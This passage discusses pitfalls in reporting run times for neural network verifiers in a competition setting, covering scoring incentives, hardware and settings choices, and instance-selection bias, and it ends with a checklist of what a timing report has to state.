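There is no bonus for speed, so a team has no reason to make its tool faster on instances it already settles in time. Timeouts, errors and "unknown" results all score zero, so a tool gets the same score whether it gives up at once or searches until the cutoff, but giving up at once makes its average run time over all runs much lower. SuperSimple, which returns "unknown" whenever its bounds fail, could look very fast on instances it never settles.

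The times also depend on the machine and settings each team chooses. Teams can pick from three machines, two with a GPU and one without. NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for every benchmark, while NNV's developers choose a method for each one. A user who doesn't tune the verifier for a new network may see longer times.

Proposers choose the instances, so they are not a random sample of regions from any wider set. Some proposers aim for difficulty, as with ReluSplitter and Kaulen's robust but hard networks. Participating teams then vote, and a benchmark needs support from at least half of them to enter the main track, which may favour benchmarks that many tools can already handle. Not all the selected instances are hard, since SuperSimple settled 46% of the main track without branch and bound.

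Selecting instances by run time can greatly change the average. Suppose 90% of a network's regions take one second each and 10% take 500 seconds, for an average of 50.9 seconds. If a proposer removes every region that a quick trial run settles within ten seconds, the average of the rest is 500 seconds. If the proposer removes every region that takes longer than a minute, the average is one second. Each average is correct for the regions it covers, but only the first describes regions drawn at random from that network.

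### What a timing report has to state

Readers can interpret an average run time only if they know:

- how the researchers chose the regions, how many there were, and whether anyone removed some after seeing a result or a run time
- the network, property, radius, tool version, settings and machine
- the cutoff for each run, and whether start-up counts towards it
- how many runs ended in each way, with separate counts for "holds", "violated", timeouts, "unknown" results, memory failures and other errors, and for any verdicts known to be wrong
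- what time the average assigns to each kind of ending, and which runs it leaves out
- the individual run times, with an identifier for each region, so that others can calculate a different average or draw the survival curve
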